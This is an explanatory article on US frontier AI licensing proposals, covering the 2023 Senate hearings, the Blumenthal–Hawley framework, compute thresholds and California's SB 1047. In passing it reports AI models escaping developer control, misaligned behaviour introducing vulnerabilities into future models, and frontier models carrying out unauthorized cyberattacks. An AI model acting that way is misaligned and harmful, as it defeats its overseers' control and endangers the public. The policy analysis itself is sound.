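# Frontier AI licensing proposals and whether they would authorize catastrophic risk

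## What is an AI license, and why would it matter who grants permission?

Frontier AI licensing would require a company to get the government's permission before it builds or releases one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers and researchers call the companies that train such models frontier developers. Members of Congress have proposed several versions of licensing since 2023, but Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026. The case for licensing starts from the fact that frontier developers say their own products carry some chance of catastrophe, yet nobody has asked the people who would suffer it whether they accept that risk.

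On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the prospectus that a US company must file before it first sells shares on the stock market. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. These statements are not strong evidence about the size of the risk, because companies list dangers in a prospectus partly so that shareholders cannot complain later that nobody warned them, and Amodei's range is a personal judgement. The filing is better evidence about who decides whether to release a model. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1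 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic disclosed that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate.

An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, responded to press reports of the draft filing. It argued that risk disclosures may or may not protect a company from its own shareholders' lawsuits, but do nothing for the public, which bears the risk "without ever having been asked". It called for a federal license as the remedy.

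### What a license does in law

A license in the strict sense is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. An authority grants it on conditions and may refuse or withdraw it. For example, the statute that the U.S. Government Publishing Office printed as *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015) makes it unlawful for anyone in the United States to manufacture, possess or use a reactor without a license from the federal nuclear commission. To get a license for a commercial reactor, a company must propose an activity whose usefulness is in proportion to the nuclear material it would consume, and must have the equipment to meet the commission's safety standards. The commission must refuse a license if it believes that granting one would endanger national security or public health and safety. One condition of the license is that the holder notify the commission at once of any accident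 that could release radioactive material above the permitted limits, and the commission may revoke the license if the holder fails to do so. A license lasts at most forty years before renewal.

Federal usage is often looser than this. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which sets the procedures for federal agencies, defines "license" to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration or any "other form of permission". This looseness has carried over into AI policy. In their 2023 framework, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted AI companies to "register with an independent oversight body", and in the next sentence they set out "licensing requirements" for the same companies. A federal lawyer could defend either word. But readers can learn little from either about whether the state could stop a company, unless the text makes clear that the authority may refuse permission.

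### The other forms of regulation

Licensing competes with several other forms of regulation, and they differ mainly in how much they leave to the company.

| Form | What the company must do | What the state decides |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell an authority that an activity exists | Who must report, but not whether the activity goes ahead |
| Disclosure law | Publish or report how it handles risk | What companies must reveal, but not how safe they must be |
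| Duty of care | Take reasonable precautions against harm | Whether the precautions were reasonable, usually in court and often after the harm |
| Mandatory audit | Let an outside examiner check its work | What the examiner checks, and whether a bad result has any consequence |
| License | Obtain permission and keep to its conditions | Whether this applicant may proceed, and on what terms |
| Ban | Refrain from the activity | That nobody may proceed |

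Approval regulation is closely related to licensing. It bars a company from developing or releasing a product until an authority has reviewed evidence about that product and agreed. Drug regulation works this way. Hawley and Blumenthal's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, takes the same approach. It would bar deployment of an advanced model until the model met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A license does not have to involve product-by-product review. For example, a licensed bank can open new accounts without seeking approval for each one.

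In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) saw the timing of the state's decision as the main advantage of licensing. A supervisor that can impose fines acts after a company has broken a rule, whereas a licensing authority acts before. They expected self-regulation to be insufficient, but they thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and worried that it would put an excessive burden on the models of 2023. That worry is now dated, because by December 2026 frontier models had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

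Some recent proposals would let the government halt AI models instead of requiring it to approve them. Senate negotiators wanted both a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a narrower power. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) explained in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* that only the Department of Commerce could act under the draft, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model.

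If officials do nothing, a model that needs a license stays unreleased, whereas one subject only to a halting power can be released. A bill can also mix the two approaches. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require the National Security Agency to review certain models before release. But according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That clause may matter more than the review requirement if the agency is too short of staff to finish on time.

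### Licensing a company, a training run, a release or an auditor

Anderljung and colleagues noted that a government could license either an activity or the entity doing it. AI policy has more options than these two, and people use the word "license" for all of them. For example, when CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discussed the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, it quoted testimony about a body "to license AI software" and then turned directly to how one might license firms.

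Licensing a company means judging whether it is fit to do this kind of work. Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act, for example, Congress itself would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or more could operate, and the company would need approval again every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her plan would also require federal approval for high-risk systems. Without a provision like this, officials might never have to examine a particular model when licensing a company.

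The earliest kind of license covers a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons for wanting one. Thieves can steal a model before its release, developers test models on a small scale and use them internally before releasing them, and a developer may never intend to release some models. The conditions could include security against theft and a risk assessment before the run begins. The nearest precedents are the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before test flights and the federal controls on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed government authorization at this stage for some advanced models, along with approval before deployment and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

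Most familiar licensing regimes apply when a product is released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as taking the same approach to advanced models. But a license required only for public release would not cover risks from a company's internal use of its models. Anthropic warned of such a risk in its prospectus. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and perform more and more of its research, so misaligned behaviour inside the company could introduce vulnerabilities into future models.

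A government can also grant permission to the organizations that test AI models. The MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verification organizations to test models, and Anthropic's draft would have outside evaluators register with the Department of Commerce. In such a system, the evaluators report on the models, but the developer doesn't need permission unless the law separately requires it.

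### Legal, safe enough, legitimate

Arguments about licensing tend to conflate three questions. One is whether an activity is legal. Releasing a frontier model in the United States without federal permission is currently legal. MeriTalk reported that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up voluntary government access to new models, explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

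Whether the activity is safe enough is a separate question. The answer depends partly on technical questions about how likely the harm is and how well the safeguards work. It also requires a judgement about how much risk the benefits justify, which test results cannot settle.

Another question is whether anyone is entitled to impose the risk on other people. A surgeon who operates without a patient's consent wrongs the patient, even if the operation is safe. A town that votes for a dam above its own houses may have properly accepted a serious danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the pursuit of superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". On the question of consent, the comparison is too favorable to the companies, because a person who plays Russian roulette risks his own life rather than other people's.

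Democratic legitimacy is the standing a decision gains when the people subject to it have a fair share in making it, directly or through representatives they can remove. A license might give that standing to a risk that would lack it if a company acted alone. A public decision that does this is an authorization. But a license might also be only a ratification, which is official acceptance of a risk the company has effectively already decided to impose.

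When an agency approves a new AI model, it could be authorizing the risk or only ratifying what the company has already decided, and the license could look the same in both cases. If elected lawmakers had openly debated how much risk to accept, and the agency was free to refuse and sometimes did, the approval has a fair claim to be an authorization. If the company had already spent billions on the model and designed the tests, and the agency had never turned anyone down, "ratification" seems the better word. Much of the dispute over AI licensing is about which of these a license would provide. That dispute is separate from the one over safety, because a license that only ratifies could still impose useful precautions, and a properly authorized risk could still end in disaster.

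### Frameworks, bills, statutes and preemption

In American politics, a framework is a nonbinding outline of what a law should contain. A bill is the full text of a proposed law that a member has formally introduced, often after circulating a discussion draft. It becomes a federal statute if the House and Senate pass it in identical form and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override his veto. Bills that have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so most of the AI bills of 2026 may lapse then. California's process is similar, except that the governor signs or vetoes bills, and "SB" before a number stands for Senate Bill.

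Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have set a ceiling, barring states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, while Trahan's November 2026 outline would set a floor, keeping state laws that protect people more. Preemption can also apply to only some state laws. The law firm DLA Piper, in *US Federal*, read the draft Great American AI Act as a threat to state laws aimed at frontier developers, but not to state laws "of general applicability". A ceiling changes who grants permission as well as how strict the rules are, because a state's voters can no longer require more than Congress did.

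### Compute thresholds

Any such law also has to identify the models it covers. Most bills do so at least partly with a compute threshold, which is a number of computing operations used in training, such as 10^26, above which the law applies. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 of them, while 29,000 such chips could finish in about 100 days. The threshold is convenient because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities.

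However, compute is only a stand-in for danger. Anderljung and colleagues proposed it as an initial way to identify the most advanced models, but noted that better data and algorithms can produce the same performance with less compute. Some proposals add financial thresholds. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, Broadband Breakfast reported. A revenue threshold spares small firms, but it would also exempt a dangerous model that has not yet earned anything.

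Lawmakers also have to define the harm. Catastrophic risk generally means the chance of mass death or of billions of dollars in damage, and each law sets its own thresholds. Under Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts summarized it, the government could seek to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

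The Blumenthal–Hawley framework proposed licensing developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models." The senators gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as an example but set no compute threshold. The Center for AI Policy, in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, pointed out that a bill based on the framework would need specific criteria for which systems require a license. The two California bills often discussed alongside the framework did not propose licenses. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, relied on a duty of care, and SB 53, which he signed in 2025, is mainly a disclosure law.

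## What did the 2023 Senate hearings and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework propose?

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework grew out of hearings that the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held in 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its ranking Republican. Six witnesses testified at the hearings of 16 May and 25 July. Four supported licenses for powerful AI systems, a fifth wanted mandatory safety tests, and the sixth, from IBM, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. In September the senators published a one-page framework that called for a license. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked that models be required to pass safety tests, but the framework did not include this requirement.

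### The May hearing

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress to regulate his own industry. Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate for regulation. In his opening statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). His written testimony proposed a weaker version, "licensing or registration requirements", along with incentives to comply (Altman, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, 2023). Congress could have met the written request by creating a register of AI models, without giving any official the power to refuse a model.

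Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana got a firmer answer when he asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make. Altman said he would create an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. He would also write safety standards focused on dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape its developer's control, and require each model to pass specific tests before deployment. Finally, he wanted experts from outside both the company and the agency to audit whether the model met the standards. This amounts to a license for the project plus an approval for each model.

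Altman was less definite about who would write the tests. In his written testimony, he wanted a broad range of experts and organizations to develop the standards and update them regularly. In 2023, OpenAI was writing its own standards. When Senator Christopher Coons asked how the company decides that a model is safe enough to deploy, Altman said it had spent well over six months on GPT-4 after training, partly on deciding what the standards would be. He also told Senator Cory Booker that society and governments as a whole should set the values and limits of AI systems. He was talking about how models behave toward users, but it is hard to see why the decision about how much catastrophic risk is acceptable should be any less public.

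Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on which models a law should cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest rule to write, though officials would have to move it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as change people's behaviour or beliefs, or help create novel biological agents. A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely than compute does, but licensing development would then require forecasting what the finished model could do.

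Altman did not think the models of May 2023 needed a license. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a scheme that would cover something so vast, he answered that he meant systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. He was therefore asking for restrictions on systems that OpenAI did not yet sell, and he told the senators to spare small companies and open-source developers.

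Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina compared AI with nuclear power, noting that companies need a license to build a nuclear plant from a commission that also governs how they build it. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need a license too, and Altman replied, "We've been calling for this." Graham then said that Congress should empower an agency to issue and revoke licenses, since the prospect of going out of business would give companies a reason to be careful, and Altman agreed. Graham focused on who could stop a company and did not discuss how much danger a plant is allowed to pose, which nuclear licensing also depends on.

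Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with Altman and Graham about the agency. She advocated "precision regulation", in which Congress would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency for the technology, she said, "I don't think so", though she allowed that some tools might need a license. She told Coons that regulators already had authority in their own fields and that Congress should not slow down action on present harms. Coons replied that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed. By the end of the hearing, however, she agreed with Booker that she could envision the need for a specialized agency.

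IBM's approach works best when an AI system has a known purpose that a regulator can examine in advance, as a hiring tool does. Hirono objected that the same general-purpose model can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud. Her objection is stronger for catastrophic misuse, because the developer does not choose how the model is used and someone planning such misuse will not apply for permission.

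The third witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, came closest to explaining when an agency should grant a license. He took the Food and Drug Administration as his model. A developer would have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough, and show qualified outside reviewers why the benefits outweigh the harms. He also wanted an agency to monitor systems after release and recall them if necessary. His test requires a public judgement about how much benefit to some people justifies how much danger to others, which a company's safety record and test scores cannot settle.

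Several participants doubted that an agency would do its job. Hawley said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue its makers in federal court. Marcus thought lawsuits had a place but warned that they can take a decade or more. He also worried about capture, because the rules might keep out small competitors while changing nothing important. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for twenty years, said Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around" them if they lacked money and scientific expertise.

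### The July and September hearings

Four days before the second hearing, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Blumenthal told witnesses at that July hearing that the commitments were a start but were vague and unenforceable. He then listed the rules on which he saw bipartisan agreement forming. According to a second *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), the list began with a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, followed by testing and auditing, preferably by a new public body; limits on certain uses of AI in elections and nuclear warfare; and more transparency about AI models.

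Dario Amodei of Anthropic recommended in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that new models "pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. The White House commitments covered this kind of testing, but Amodei wanted legislation to make it compulsory for all models and to require a pass before deployment. Although he did not explicitly ask for a license, this is approval regulation, because a model that failed could not be deployed. He accepted that the standards might slow AI development substantially and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome".

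Amodei's main evidence came from biology. Over six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether AI models could supply the specialized knowledge needed for a biological attack but not available in textbooks or on Google. They found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the missing steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that models might fill in all of them within two to three years, and urged Congress to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026. He described the study only in outline and offered senators a private briefing on the rest. That may have been prudent, but it meant the public could not check the evidence for the restraints he proposed.

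Amodei suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specializes in measurement, should oversee the tests. At the hearing he said he was open to a new agency or an existing one, as long as it acted fast. He was much more concerned about whether the tests would work. Without a way to measure the dangers, he said, the regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". He also expected that at least one model would pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe, so he wanted the authorities to be able to recall models.

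To show how much tests can vary, Blumenthal said that Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts to look for biological dangers, while another company, which he did not name, had reportedly given the task to graduate students. Both companies could truthfully have said that they had tested their models. Amodei agreed that the law should require testers to have a very high level of expertise, and he wanted the requirements to change as researchers learned which tests were reliable.

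Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, gave licensing its clearest endorsement in July. He wanted licenses for people and organizations. License holders would have standardized duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm, independent auditors could examine them, and the authorities would restrict AI systems with "unacceptable levels of risk". He estimated that good regulation and liability rules might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of about a hundred. He did not explain the calculation to the senators, so the number is best read as a rough expression of his view that regulation would greatly reduce the danger but not remove it.

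Bengio also argued for a single agency, saying that Congress cannot write every necessary protection into a statute when nobody knows what the rules should be in one, two or three years. This is a good reason to delegate, but unelected officials would then decide which levels of risk are unacceptable unless Congress first gave them a standard.

Stuart Russell said he supported licensing, third-party testing, a national agency and an international coordinating body. He put more weight on removing dangerous systems from the market. He proposed that the government recall any system that broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons, until the developer could show that it would never do so again. He thought the threat of recall would push companies to spend money on understanding their systems. He said no agency could match the companies' resources, because about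 $10 billion a month was going into startups working on artificial general intelligence, roughly ten times the National Science Foundation's budget.

Russell also gave the senators an example of an explicit risk standard. As he recalled, nuclear regulators originally required a plant's designers to show that a major accident in the reactor core would happen no more than once in 10,000 years. Regulators later tightened the limit to once in a million years, and then to once in ten million. Engineers could meet such a standard because they understood the materials and the designs, but Russell said the corresponding understanding of AI was in its infancy. An AI agency could therefore set a numerical limit, but in 2023 no applicant could have shown that its model met it.

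At its third hearing, on 12 September, the subcommittee heard from Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). The Senate majority leader was due to host the first of a separate series of AI forums the next day.

### The framework, clause by clause

Licensing is the first of the framework's five headings. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models used in "high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. This combines Altman's approach, which depends on what a model can do, with Montgomery's, which depends on what people use it for. A firm selling face-matching software to the police and the developer of GPT-4 would therefore apply to the same body for the same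 kind of license, although the worst harm that could result is very different in the two cases.

A license would require the company to register information about its models and to maintain four programs:

- risk management, by which a company identifies and reduces the dangers of its products
- testing before deployment
- data governance, which covers how a company collects and handles data
- reporting of adverse incidents

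The last of these addressed a gap that Blumenthal had pointed out in July. He said that aviation authorities collect reports of accidents, but that an AI company that discovered an alarming failure had no duty to tell anyone. All three witnesses indicated that they would support such a duty.

The oversight body would have authority to audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, that covers applicants but not companies that already hold a license, though a bill would presumably cover both. The difference matters because developers keep changing their models, and an audit during the application would provide little information about a model trained two years later.

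The senators also wanted the oversight body to cooperate with other enforcers, and suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside it. Both senators had been state attorneys general. If the federal body did nothing about a violation, a state official with a separate electorate could still act. But this power alone would not let a state impose stricter rules.

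The body's staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, meant to limit capture and the "revolving door" of people moving between the regulator and the companies it regulates. Such rules could stop an official from approving a model made by a company in which he owns shares. They would do less about an honest official who depends on the company's engineers to explain what the model does. Blumenthal had warned in May about agencies without enough money or expertise, but the framework does not commit any funding.

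The second heading includes private rights of action, which let individuals sue. Congress would ensure that the oversight body and private plaintiffs can hold AI companies liable when their systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms that courts recognize. It would also clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. Hawley had suggested private lawsuits in May, and Blumenthal added in July that they are a good check if an agency becomes captive to an industry. They are a better check on ordinary harms than on catastrophic ones, since a court can do little for the victims of an engineered pandemic.

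The oversight body would run a public database where consumers and researchers could look up AI models and systems, along with significant incidents and failures that caused harm. Developers would have to disclose essential information about training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to users and to companies deploying their systems. Independent researchers would get the data they need to evaluate a model's performance. The public would learn far more than it knew in 2023, mostly about systems already in use.

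The remaining provisions cover export controls on advanced models and hardware, labels for AI-generated deepfakes, control over personal data, limits on generative AI for children, and "safety brakes" for high-risk uses. In the July hearing, Blumenthal had used "safety brakes" to mean a way to shut down an AI system that was out of control. The framework's only examples are telling people when AI is making decisions about them and letting them ask for a human review. These are sensible consumer protections, but they would not stop a model that was copying itself across the internet.

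The framework did not mention biological weapons, loss of control or catastrophe, although these dangers dominated the July testimony. A bill could have covered them through the risk management and testing programs, and the senators may well have intended that. But the framework did not require the oversight body to treat a chance of mass death differently from an inaccurate face match.

### What the senators left undecided

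The most important omission is a standard for granting or refusing a license. The framework makes a license conditional on "maintaining" the four programs but does not specify what results they must produce. Suppose a company tests a new model before release and finds that it can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a dangerous pathogen. The company records the finding in its risk management files, decides that its safeguards are good enough and releases the model. The framework's wording would give the oversight body no reason to withdraw the license. On this point the senators asked for less than the companies did, since Altman and Amodei had both proposed that a model must pass its tests.

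Sensible officials might reject a risk management program that let such a model through, and a bill could define an adequate program as one that keeps the danger below some level. The bill's drafters would then have to choose that level, and its absence is the framework's second omission. The framework contains no number like the ones Russell quoted for nuclear reactors, and no rule like the one Marcus suggested, under which benefits must outweigh harms. It also does not require the oversight body to choose a level. Without one, companies are likely to apply their own risk tolerance, because their managers have to use some level in deciding what to release.

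The framework is also unclear about which act needs permission. Altman had spoken of both development and release. The framework, like Blumenthal's list in July, calls for licensing companies. Its licensing clause requires testing before deployment but mentions no other stage in a model's life. A licensed company could therefore apparently start a training run of any size without further permission, and use the finished model internally for as long as it liked. If the danger is that the model could be stolen, or could escape during training, the state would have agreed to that danger when it licensed the company, possibly years before anyone had planned the model.

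The senators called the oversight body independent, but did not say who would appoint its members, how long they would serve or who could remove them. "Independent" could mean independent of the industry, of the president or of both. A commission whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms would be at least weakly accountable to voters. A panel of experts chosen by other experts might understand the models better, but voters could not hold anyone responsible for its decisions at an election.

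Finally, the framework gives the public no role in licensing decisions. People could look up a model in the database and sue after it harmed them, but they would have no right to see an application, comment on it, demand a hearing or challenge an approval in court before the model was released. Federal law might supply some of these rights by default, depending on how Congress set up the licensing body, but a bill would have to specify which ones apply.

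These gaps determine whether a license would have authorized a catastrophic risk, in the sense of giving it democratic standing. It could have done so in two main ways. Congress could have debated how much risk to accept and written a standard into the statute for officials to apply. Or, following Bengio's argument that lawmakers cannot foresee what the rules should be, Congress could have left the decision to an accountable agency and set a procedure requiring it to hear from the people at risk first. The framework has neither such a standard nor such a procedure. A license under it would certify that a company had four programs in place. Many companies might take more care if they had to maintain such programs and report their failures, but nobody in government would have decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

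A one-page outline cannot contain a licensing statute, so it would be unfair to blame the senators for all these omissions. They may also have postponed the hardest choices on purpose, because a Democrat and a Republican can more easily agree that AI companies need a license than on what would justify refusing one. The omissions matter because people have often cited the framework as a proposal to license frontier AI, as though calling for a license settled how much the state would decide.

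### What became of the framework

Congress never enacted the framework's licensing regime. The senators had moved faster on liability, introducing the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act before the July hearing. That bill covered part of the framework's second heading and, according to Hawley, would let Americans sue AI companies. Hawley complained in July that senators talked a great deal about controlling large technology companies but had made "absolutely zero movement" toward a vote on meaningful legislation. In 2025, he and Blumenthal proposed a federal evaluation program that developers would have to take part in before deploying advanced models.

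## Did California's SB 1047 permit catastrophic risk or forbid it?

SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release a large AI model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. It did not define how much risk was unreasonable, and companies would not have needed anyone's approval before a release. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, five months after Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework. Both chambers of the California legislature passed an amended version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Unlike the framework, SB 1047 was a complete legal text, so readers can work out which decisions the state would have made and which it would have left to the companies.

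### Which models and which harms

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by giving one of these a large amount of further training. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation. As the blogger thezvi noted in *Guide to SB 1047*, the agency could therefore exempt some models but could not extend the law to cheaper ones. Because computing tends to get cheaper, a developer might eventually have built a model that was as dangerous as the ones lawmakers had in mind but too cheap for the law to cover.

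The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
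- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill did not define how many deaths or injuries count as mass casualties. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the outside groups that sponsored the bill. He explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the exclusion for available information would not apply to a model that combined obscure virology papers into a method for making a bioweapon.

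### How the first version would have worked

The bill that Wiener introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. A company planning to train a covered model would have gone through these steps:

1. Before training, the company considers whether it can make a "positive safety determination". To do so, it must be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model will have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one, even after someone modifies it. A hazardous capability is one that makes a critical harm significantly easier to cause.
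2. If the company can make the determination, it sends the Division a certification under penalty of perjury that explains why. Most of the bill's safety duties then no longer apply to the model.
3. If it cannot, it may still train the model, but it must protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, follow official guidance and write a safety protocol. It must not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains.
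4. After training, the company tests the model and may make the determination at that point. It has until 30 days after release to certify this to the Division.
5. If it still cannot make the determination, it may release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remains. It then certifies its compliance every year.

Like a license, a positive safety determination changed what a company had to do, but the company would have made the determination itself. The Division could review annual certifications, publish summaries and advise the Attorney General about possible violations, but the bill gave it no power to reject a certification or delay a release. Its power lay in writing guidance, which a company without a determination had to follow. Officials could therefore have set demanding general rules, but they would not have decided whether a particular model was safe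 enough.

A company could also make a determination for its model if the model would perform worse on all the relevant benchmarks than another model that already had one. One company's mistake could therefore have spread to others.

A false certification was perjury only if the person making it knew it was untrue. An executive who lied about the test results would have risked prosecution, but one who honestly misjudged the model would not. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), opponents often misrepresented the meaning of perjury. Even without perjury, a determination was unreasonable if the company ignored a danger that another developer or a government safety body had identified by the time of release, and the company remained subject to all the duties it had tried to avoid.

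Lawmakers adjusted this mechanism during the spring. The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) protected a company that made a good-faith error if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties. Eight days later, lawmakers renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", made seeking one optional, and extended the penalty of perjury to the annual certifications. They removed the exemption in June, before the better-known amendments of August.

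### What the August amendments changed

Anthropic influenced the August amendments. In a letter on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Anthropic wanted the bill to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account.

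| | As introduced in February | As passed in August |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a Board of Frontier Models to approve its rules |
| Company's report | Certification to the Division, in some cases under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance to the Attorney General, with no new criminal penalty |
| What the safety protocol must offer | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk |
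| Official guidance | The company must follow it unless its model has a positive determination | The company must consider it |
| Training a model despite an unreasonable risk | Forbidden unless the model has a positive determination | Not expressly forbidden |
| Using a model despite an unreasonable risk | Forbidden for commercial, public or widespread use, unless the model has a positive determination | Forbidden for nearly all uses except training and testing |
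| Civil penalties | Available for any violation | Mainly for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |

Reasonable assurance requires a protocol that gives good grounds for believing a disaster will not happen, whereas reasonable care concerns the company's conduct. Calvin wrote that the sponsors accepted the change from assurance to care because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The change is fair to developers, but it means a company could meet its duty of care and still cause a catastrophe.

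The amendments removed the flat ban on starting a dangerous training run, although the bill still required companies to take reasonable care before training to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk. But the amendments also appeared to extend the ban on using a dangerous model to work inside the company, such as writing software or doing research.

The proposed Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine. The governor would have appointed five, subject to Senate confirmation, including experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two each. Each could have removed its own appointees, so the board would have answered to voters at least indirectly, which the Blumenthal–Hawley framework left open. However, the board would have had no say over individual models and could only have approved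 general rules on audits and compute thresholds, along with nonbinding safety guidance.

In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It believed the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but said it was not certain. "Halfway" seems about right, since penalties now mostly depended on harm, as Anthropic had wanted, but companies still had to meet many requirements before any harm occurred.

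### What a company would have had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or derivative under the developer's control. The requirement did not cover copies on other people's computers, even if the developer had let anyone download the model.

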